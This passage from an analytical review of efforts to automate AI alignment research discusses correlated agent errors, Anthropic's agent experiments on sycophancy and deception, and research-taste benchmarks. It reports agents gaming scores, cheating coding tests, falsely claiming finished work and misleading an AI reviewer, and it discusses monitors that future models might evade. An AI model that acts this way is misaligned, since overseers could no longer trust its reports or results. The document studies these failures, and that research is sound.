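Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second agent's approval adds less assurance than a second person's might. Using models from different companies may not help much. In the tests of Lean translations, Gemini accepted almost every translation that GPT-5.2 accepted.

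The body of the paper adds that agents will produce far more research than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but nobody has yet measured how agents' undetected errors in alignment research compare with people's. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. They worry mainly about agents doing harder work that is further from anything people can verify.

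*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* is more hopeful. It argues that if agents are about as earnest as human employees and stay that way, a habit of seeking the truth should carry over to much harder tasks, and the situation would be no worse than if people did the research. Researchers can partly test whether agents are that earnest, and some results from early 2026 were bad. On impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat coding tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples.

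Newer models may do better, but earnestness wouldn't be enough. A thousand earnest copies of one model could all make the same mistake, while a thousand earnest people with different training will disagree about at least some things. Whole human fields have also shared mistakes, as physicists did with the aether, so the difference is one of degree. But physicists had experiments to correct them, and their mistake did no terrible harm in the meantime.

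#### Ten correct papers and a wrong conclusion

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every piece of research in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next system isn't hiding a goal of its own. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, together they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would.

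The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company starts with a 50% estimate that its system has a hidden goal, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety double ten times, from 1:1 to 1,024:1, and the company's estimate of the risk falls to about 0.1%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then about 5%, roughly 50 times the first estimate. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would barely change this, because they would not change the chance that the theory is wrong. Agents are very good at producing such papers, but the company would learn far more from one good test of the theory.

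Safety engineers already have ways to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These methods work for known connections, such as two papers that use the same technique, but the dangerous connection may be a shared assumption that nobody has noticed. A company could also ask an agent to pick the few most important papers. Those would be easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's choice.

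Debate between AI systems doesn't solve this either, at least in its current forms. It works best when a conclusion follows from a chain of steps, because the judge can settle the dispute by checking a single step. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that affect one another, so two debaters could agree about each of the ten papers and still combine them wrongly.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then testing whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People could examine the smaller set much more carefully. However, if the original papers share a bad assumption, new studies that predict their conclusions well may share it.

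#### The insights an agent leaves out

Much of the optimism about automated research depends on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute. If alignment is like this, people could reward agents for useful insights without being able to come up with those insights themselves.

Wentworth objected that this only covers what the agent offers. If he asked an AI whether a paper was missing an important idea and it named one, he could usually check whether it was right, but if it answered that the paper looked good, he had no way to check that nothing was missing. He said language models had already praised his own work while overlooking a basic confusion in it.

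Carlsmith replied that other research has the same problem, assuming the AI isn't deliberately holding back. Someone who asks an AI for a more efficient model design can measure whether the suggestion works, but can't tell whether the AI overlooked a better one. He was looking for reasons alignment would be harder to automate than other research, and didn't think this was one. Wentworth roughly agreed with the comparison, though he thought it left open which training methods would make AI good at this kind of work in any field. Another commenter proposed a lower standard, under which agents need only be about as good as human researchers at raising important considerations.

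The comparison works for generating ideas but not for approving a system. If an AI overlooks a better design, the company gets a slightly less efficient model, but if it misses the one flaw in a safety assessment, the assessment's conclusion may be false. Elsewhere in his essay, Carlsmith similarly says that a company can usually recover from a failed training run but may not get a second chance after a failed safety case.

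In mathematics, a proof solves this problem by ruling out every counterexample, including those nobody has thought of. During the Fermat project, one reviewer agent approved a false lemma and another found the counterexample, but even if both had missed it, Lean would have rejected any attempted proof of the lemma. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a safety assessment can't rule out flaws they missed.

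Researchers could estimate how often agents miss flaws by planting known ones, as Carlsmith suggests doing with philosophical arguments. But people can only plant the kinds of flaw they already know about, and recognizing a new kind often requires a new concept. For example, before Seidel described uniform convergence, nobody could have deliberately left that condition out of a proof to see whether a reviewer noticed.

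#### Learning from an easier task

If people can't judge work on the real task, they might train agents on an easier one and hope the skill carries over. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest, and the easier task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks seem closely related, and an agent that predicts results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

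The agent may also have learned only what the existing tests measure. If those tests define a lie wrongly, the agent can get excellent scores while learning the wrong definition. The problem gets worse once agents also invent the measures. One bad measure could then affect every later study that tries to improve scores on it, much as a bad definition in a formal library affects every theorem stated with it.

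Premise 3 could therefore still hold, but only if evaluation is good enough to catch shared assumptions and missing ideas, which are the hardest things to test with known answers.

### Time and the race with capabilities research

Premise 4 depends partly on how fast agents speed up capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, argued in another comment that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue, or later by the world's production of chips and electricity, while measuring progress in alignment depends on human judgement, which can be wrong. A company can also recover from a failed attempt to build a more capable system, but a failure of alignment might be permanent.

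Wei Dai concluded that no amount of effort on automating alignment can remove this risk, so society needs norms or laws to slow capabilities research. Carlsmith largely agreed. He thought it "very possible" that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, and said restraint would matter even if alignment research were successfully automated.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, makes the argument more precise by comparing how each can be tested. People could train an AI to make money with a pretend trading account, then with a real one, and then by running a company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but a reckless company could try all of them and learn from the results. The most direct test of alignment is to release a superintelligent system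 and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests, such as whether research looks good to human reviewers, may not show whether the research would prevent one.

How serious this is depends on whether AI improves gradually. Researchers should be able to learn a good deal about the next system from tests on today's systems if it is only a little more capable, but they may learn very little if there is a sudden jump. According to the same note, alignment research doesn't have to move as fast as capabilities research overall, which would be hard to measure anyway. Researchers just have to solve alignment for each level of capability before companies reach it.

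*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* accepts that safety research is harder to verify and may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs, but argues that it isn't drastically different from other research. The similarity probably holds for much of the daily work. It doesn't help much with premise 4, because safety research could closely resemble biology and still fall behind. Carlsmith himself worries that companies will automate AI research first, and sciences like biology too late for alignment researchers to benefit from the lessons.

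Companies can create more time for alignment research by slowing down. In July 2026, after a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra models. The computing power going to experiments with those models fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of that increase went to alignment. A pause on one type of model gives alignment researchers more time only for that model, unless the company also decides how to use the freed computing power.

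### How far the comparison with mathematics goes

Carlsmith counts mathematics among the fields where people evaluate research well, and it supports him in one important way, because it shows that a field can make progress on its concepts without a formal checker for them. Mathematicians came to agree over time that Hausdorff's definition of open sets was a good one, and they relied on their own judgment rather than a proof assistant.

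The AI results of 2026 also support the optimists' case a little. Experts expected a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, but it needed none. Some alignment problems that seem to need deep conceptual research may likewise need only a lot of ordinary work. Nobody can be sure which ones, so it makes sense to have agents try them.

But mathematicians had proofs to help them judge their concepts. Lakatos's students saw from the picture frame that their theorem was about the wrong class of solids. A good concept also made later proofs shorter. Philosophers have counterexamples too, such as an obvious lie that a bad definition of lying misses, but they usually lack a result that forces everyone to accept that the definition failed.

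Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher who commented on the essay, made a similar point about science. Some people see early that an idea is right, from hints and from how well it fits with everything else, and then collect evidence until the others have to agree, as happened with plate tectonics. Bad ideas in philosophy can survive much longer because nobody can collect such evidence against them. Byrnes thought Carlsmith should drop his three categories and talk only about how hard research is to verify. Carlsmith accepted that this is what matters in the end, but wanted to keep discussing the reasons, since experiments and formal methods explain much of why some fields are easier to verify than others.

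Alignment falls somewhere between philosophy and mathematics. Researchers can test many ideas on current models, so they aren't limited to argument as philosophers often are. But they can't wait as long as mathematicians can to find their mistakes. Cauchy's faulty theorem did no great harm in the 26 years before Seidel explained the error.

The formalization projects are also a rare case of the same agent doing both checkable and uncheckable work. Claude Code's proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which Lean could check, was correct, but the expert reviewer found fault with nearly all its definitions, which needed judgement. This is only one project, but it is evidence against the hope that an agent that is good at checkable work will automatically be good at work that needs judgement.

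The same hope appears in proposals to make AI good at philosophy by applying ways of reasoning that worked in fields with checkable answers. An essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, defends one such proposal. It concedes that philosophy might require different ways of reasoning, but argues that this approach may bring us as close to the right answers as we can get. That could be reason enough to try it in philosophy, but a company deciding whether a system is safe to release also needs to know how close its answers are to the right ones.

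## Experiments in which agents worked on measurable alignment problems

Some alignment problems already have a score that researchers are willing to use, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when a user pushes back. Agents should do best on these problems, because they can try an idea, score it and try again without asking anyone. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme ran three projects of this kind.

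### A3 and its fixed recipe

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes a system of agents that repairs a single fault in a language model by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on chosen examples). The system starts from one example of bad behaviour and guesses what kind of request triggers it. It then writes 20 requests of that kind and 20 harmless lookalikes, tests the model on them, and uses the results to make its next guesses. After ten rounds, it fine-tunes the model on the data it has collected, trying different mixtures and settings until the model behaves better without losing other abilities or refusing harmless requests.

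The lookalikes stop the model from overcorrecting. A model trained against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, would resist even users who were right if it learned only to resist pushback. So A3's sycophancy data includes conversations in which the user corrects the model's wrong first answer.

A3 reduced a small Qwen model's failure rate on an outside test of sycophancy from 68% to 42%, while the model's scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed. The improvement was much smaller for a Llama model, which lost other skills so easily during training that A3 devoted 85% of the training data to preventing this.

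People had picked the faults, described the correct behaviour and chosen fine-tuning as the main remedy, which left A3 to write the examples and adjust the settings. In Anthropic's next study, the agents had to come up with the method too.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed a way to use existing models to study how people could train systems whose work they can't judge well. A small model stands in for the people and labels training data, with many mistakes. The researchers then train a larger model on those labels and measure how far it outperforms the small one.

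The measure is called *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the larger model does when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the student has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling.

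In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call a problem *outcome-gradable* if a fixed measure can score the result automatically. They say most alignment research today is not outcome-gradable. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, using a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with four billion.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 0.97. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, the student would be right 64.6% of the time with the researchers' best result and 79.4% with the agents' result. The agents worked a total of about 800 hours, which cost roughly $18,000.

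Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing results with the others and a server that returned scores. The researchers didn't tell the agents what steps to follow. When they had prescribed a sequence (propose ideas, plan, write code, run it), the agents did worse, because they rushed into full experiments when a small test would have shown whether the idea was sound.

Pointing each agent in a different, deliberately vague direction, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data, improved the results. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic, they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, but this was well short of the winning run's 0.97. People therefore contributed something to that run by making the agents' ideas more varied.

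The comparison with people is also uneven in ways the scores don't show. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this unlimited scoring made the test set more like a practice set. Some of the agents' lead must come from having so many tries.

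#### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' better methods, which scored 0.78, treats the weak teacher as a witness who is sometimes wrong. It goes like this:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which reply is better. Repeat the question with different wordings and with the replies in both orders, to see which way the model leans and how steady its opinion is.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example. The method never sees the correct labels, so it works this out from clues such as how confident the teacher is and whether the two models agree.
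3. Combine the two opinions into a new label, using Bayes' rule.
4. Train the strong model on the new labels.
5. Use the trained model's opinions to improve the estimates and the labels, then go through the cycle once more.

The third step matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong model gives reply A a 70% probability of being better, the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. The odds of A against B are 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.28 to 0.18, so the new label favors A, with a 61% probability, instead of the teacher's choice. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the odds would be 0.07 to 0.27, and the new label would favor B.

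Statisticians have estimated the error rates of unreliable observers in much this way since the 1970s. The agents' contribution was to recognize that the method suited this problem and to use the strong model's answers before training as the second observer. Like several of the AI proofs in mathematics, their solution combines known tools well.

A few of the other methods are more unusual. One that scored 0.93 needs no labels and rewards the model for confident answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. They could still understand everything the agents proposed, and found checking the ideas much quicker than coming up with them would have been.

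#### Other tasks and a bigger model

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, which were to judge whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, about double the best human-tuned result for code. The second recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. It relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

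They also tried the witness method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. This failure is the main reason for caution about the 0.97, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* mentions it in the headline.

The production model had only weak preferences when the researchers asked it to choose between two replies, and this is probably what went wrong. As the arithmetic above shows, if the strong model's preference is close to 50–50, Bayes' rule favors the label from any teacher who is right more than half the time, so the new labels hardly differ from the old ones. The researchers had asked for only an A or B. They suspect that letting the model reason first would have produced stronger preferences, but they didn't test this.

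Wen and colleagues report that the method Anthropic tried on Sonnet scored 0.78 and call it one of the top performers, though Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective one. The trial is therefore little evidence of how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. But it shows that a method can work very well on the models and data the agents used to find it and have no effect on others.

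### Ten failures with public benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested for this more thoroughly, using ten faults that already had public benchmarks. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, after four other agents had surveyed the literature for them.

Before testing each method, an agent wrote a short paper describing the idea. An AI monitor checked the code, and the agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small open-weight model. The agent could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data. The agents tested roughly 150 methods for most of the failures.

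#### How the score works

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Suppose a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 of the gap on three benchmarks. The product is 0.02, so the score is its cube root, about 0.27. An ordinary average would give 0.45, even though the method barely worked on the third benchmark. A zero on any benchmark would make the whole score zero, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

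The top of the scale in the April study was the performance the student could achieve with correct labels. In this study it is perfect performance, so a score of 0.4 is harder to get.

The agents improved the score on all ten failures, though by very different amounts:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
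| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
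| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's belief instead of sticking to the truth | 26% |

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Nearly all of them did better in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents awkward conversations for another and scores its worst behavior.

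The gains came with side effects. The study's earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that models became worse at following detailed instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but their check used so few test questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The revised version says the methods "largely" preserve these abilities, and its title no longer contains "Reliably".

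#### What happened with fewer checks

In further runs, the results depended heavily on which tests people had chosen. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team hadn't seen, the method closed 2% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second. They repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

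Refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, twelve agents worked on ten safety problems at once. Their best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48 but was disqualified because it made the model too ready to refuse harmless requests, and every method that scored in between was disqualified for the same reason. The researchers had anticipated this and written the rule in advance. Without that rule, the agents would have produced a less useful model with a score more than twice as high.

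A higher benchmark score didn't always mean a safer model, either. The researchers took four deception methods from different places in the rankings and audited them with Petri, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the bottom of the rankings 8.1, one from the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7, so the audit showed no improvement from the middle to the top. On prompt injection, the winner was only slightly better than the middle method. Eight methods are too few to say whether this is a general pattern, but it's what one would expect if the agents had first fixed the fault and then fit the benchmarks.

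#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to design a training method. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

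But the people never saw the results after the research team ran their designs, while the agents could look at a score and fix whatever had gone wrong. This matters a great deal because the score is a geometric mean, so one benchmark that fails to improve brings the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. An experienced researcher might have fixed some of these after seeing a single result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which pushes it up. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

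Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure is the average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

Those two methods also rest on the same idea. The small model in the deception tests says that the capital of Australia is Canberra when asked plainly, but it may say Sydney if the user offers a tip for a different answer. The top human proposal was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to the plain question. The agents' winning method did this too, and added pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model therefore had to learn to correct falsehoods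 and couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. On this failure at least, the agents seem to have won by refining an idea that a person also had.

#### Did human ideas help the agents?

The researchers next gave each human idea to a fresh team of agents as a starting point. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully first, and could then change or drop it. In 30 of these runs, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

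Chen and colleagues suggest this could mean that agents no longer need human guidance on problems like these. But both groups had read the same survey of human research, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding one more human idea. It did not test how the agents would do without the literature. In a small test on sycophancy, teams without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap with a literature survey and 20.7% without one, though each figure comes from a single run.

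Giving the five agents on a team five different human ideas didn't help either. These teams tried a wider range of approaches at first, but within about 20 methods their approaches were no more varied than those of the other teams. In April, different starting points had helped a lot. The results may differ because the April agents got a vague area to explore, while the August agents got a finished design they could try and abandon.

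#### Methods from the literature

Without guidance, the agents mostly used methods they had read about. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones, usually with a standard algorithm.

The agents did find good ways to combine such techniques. The winning method for sycophancy steers the model's internal activity away from sycophancy while it writes, then trains the model on the less sycophantic answers that result. It closed 26.4% of the gap. When the researchers allowed only plain fine-tuning on example answers, the agents never closed more than 6% of the gap, whatever data they used, so the choice of training method mattered much more than the choice of data.

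To test whether the agents could be more original, the researchers had an AI judge reject any proposal it didn't rate as surprising enough. On a 100-point novelty scale, the winning method's score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41, so the agents' winning methods looked about as novel as the human ones even without the judge. However, language models produced all these ratings, and agents that have to satisfy an AI judge may partly be learning what it rates as surprising.

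The more novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary winners on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power-seeking was much safer than the ordinary winner, but the one for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary winner and only slightly better than the untrained model.

So agents can move away from the literature when something pushes them to, and this sometimes helps. But none of their ideas was a new concept in the way that Hausdorff's open sets were. The judges were rating training techniques, and people had already defined sycophancy and power seeking and decided how to detect them.

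#### A run on an early version of Claude

Most of this work was on models far smaller than commercial ones. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only write training data. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reaches 72%.

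The winning solution used about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic says makes it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds because Anthropic's procedure has to deal with much more than ten failures, and the agent had spent 60 hours improving its results on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. The early version had also already had some training on alignment-related data, so the agent did not start from nothing.

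Anthropic wanted to see whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one, but the two models were nearly equal in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the index the researchers used, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Still, the model being aligned was a production model, and the agent came within seven points of the result of Anthropic's own training, which is much better than the April trial on Sonnet 4.

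### What people supplied

In all three projects, people had settled what the agents should improve before the agents started.

| | A3, March | Weak teacher, April | Ten failures, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | People chose three faults | People chose a problem that OpenAI researchers had set out in 2023 | People chose ten known failures |
| Measure | People set the targets and described correct behaviour; an AI judge applied the description | Performance gap recovered, from earlier human work | Public benchmarks that people checked by hand, with rules against side effects |
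| Data | The agents wrote most of it, starting from one example | People prepared it and hid the correct labels | People chose the test data; the agents built the training data |
| Method | People chose fine-tuning; the agents tuned it | Agents, starting from vague directions | Agents, after a survey of the literature |

Agents in these experiments had more responsibility than those in the big formalization projects in one respect, because they chose the approach as well as carrying it out. But they didn't write the measures, which are the nearest thing these studies have to formal definitions. In the formalization projects, agents wrote most of the formal definitions.

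The code for all three projects is public. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the figures come only from Anthropic and its fellows.

### How often the agents gamed the score

In the April study, the agents repeatedly found ways to score well without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work. The tricks were so hard to prevent on mathematics and code that the researchers used only the chat task for the main search.

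The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. But some methods that exploited quirks in the mathematics and code data also did well on the harder test questions the researchers had set aside to catch such methods, because those questions had the same quirks. The researchers concluded that people should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

In August, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, the agent tried to get a high score by luck, and in some it tried to mislead the AI reviewer. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a method that the study reports.

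A 2.4% rate is low, but it comes to about four attempts for each failure. Because the best of 150 entries wins, a single undetected success can become the headline result. The figure also includes only attempts the monitor caught. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and it relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because these agents still tend to write down what they are doing, but it warns that future models may not.

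*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see how often agents would take them. In a large majority of the cases where agents cheated, they had named the shortcut or questioned the method, which should help a monitor that can read their reasoning. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested whether current research agents can pinpoint where a piece of work games its measure, and found that they aren't good enough at it.

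### Is designing evaluations the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals", meaning tests that agents can work towards without learning to exploit them. In its summary, Anthropic says only that this shift could happen.

They seem to be right about problems like these. The August agents could produce 150 methods in two days, so methods were no longer scarce. The quality of the winning method depended on whether people had chosen several benchmarks, limited refusals and hidden the right data. The single-benchmark teams worked just as hard but produced almost nothing of general use.

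The production trial on Sonnet 4 fits the claim less well. The evaluation worked, since it showed that the method failed, but the team lacked a method that suited the larger model. Agents might have found one if they could have searched on that model, but this would have cost far more than experiments on small models.

A month before the April study, Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the bottleneck was turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. He thought AI systems could suggest ways to make a worry precise, but people would still have to judge whether the result captured what they were worried about. He didn't expect this to change within 18 months.

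*Aligning Autoresearch*, from late October, provides some evidence for this. It studied how people direct agents that create benchmarks, the work that Wen and colleagues expect to become scarce. People still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with the ideas.

Agents can already do a good part of the work of building an evaluation, but deciding what it should measure is harder to hand over to them. A3 turned one example of bad behaviour into hundreds of test questions. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would do something similar for newly discovered failures, so a shortage of tests may not last.

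One of the deception benchmarks counts a model as lying when its answer under pressure contradicts its answer to a neutral question. This definition is sensible and makes the problem measurable, but a model that told the same lie in both situations would pass. The agents' winning method trains the model to give the same answer with and without pressure, so it fits this definition very closely, and the score gave the agents no reason to question the definition.

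Another limit is that the agents relied on quick experiments. Their great advantage was that they could try many methods, each of which took about half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model has been working on its own for days. If one test took a week, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks to test 150 methods, and choosing well what to try would matter much more than it did here. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many varied ideas may make up for a lack of research taste, but that depends on each test being quick.

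They also hope that progress on the weak-teacher problem will let agents take on the rest of alignment research. If a strong model can learn well from poor supervision, people could train agents on tasks they can only judge roughly, including the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues think are different in kind. But calculating performance gap recovered requires correct labels to set the ceiling, so on those tasks people would have to trust a method because it had worked elsewhere. The second-best method from April worked on chat and mathematics but worsened performance on code.

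## Tests of whether models can judge research ideas

People chose the problems for the agents that worked on sycophancy and deception, so the agents never had to judge whether those problems were worth solving. Where no automatic score exists, someone has to make that judgment without knowing how the work will turn out. For example, a researcher with four months could study whether models behave differently when they suspect a test or whether they can evade monitoring, and there is no benchmark for which project matters more. There is also no benchmark for choosing between two definitions of a lie. Mathlib similarly relies on people to decide whether a definition belongs in the library.

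Researchers call this kind of judgement "research taste", which *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another, and current models seem much better at designing experiments and interpreting results than at picking problems.

TasteVal tests only how well models design and interpret experiments. Each model decided which experiments to run on eight open-ended AI research problems, and the same separate coding agent carried them out for every model. Sherburn compared how much computing power the models and human experts needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but all of it is above the human level.

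*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) also examined how well models choose research problems in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### How TASTE works

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models' judgement in AI safety. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, a model has to predict which one an experienced safety researcher preferred.

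Baig and colleagues started with 93 projects that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated them. The model then wrote new proposals in answer to 45 such questions, and several rounds of filtering left three per question. One question was how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. One of the proposals for it was to check whether a model that has seen records of its own earlier runs, which contain clues such as response delays, gets better at attacking the system that monitors it.

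Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher). Four people scored each proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other about which proposal was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher reported "strong" confidence after a discussion. Those preferences matched the other pair's 68% of the time.

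Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs. On the final 92 pairs, other researchers' scores agree with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the estimate is 83%.

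So the 77% agreement rate among safety researchers covers only the pairs of research ideas where one researcher was sure and saw a big difference. On most of the other pairs, the experts had no shared opinion for a model to match.

### What a score of 60% means

The best model in the August study, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. The worst scored about 41%.

With so few pairs, luck matters a lot. If we treat each pair as an independent trial, the standard error of Fable's score is

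√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.051

and the 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either side of 60%, or roughly 50% to 70%. Fable could be no better than a coin, or not far behind the researchers. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals and three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers.

Fable was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the top score would typically be about 60%, so Fable's score is weak evidence that any model has research judgement.

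Other results are better signs that Fable wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it improved by as much when it had to score proposals one at a time. It also got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That leaves only about four correct answers on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing.

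Baig and colleagues think this happened because models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions to ignore this. When the researchers hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on those 18 pairs. The bias looks fixable, so Fable might score above 60% with a better prompt.

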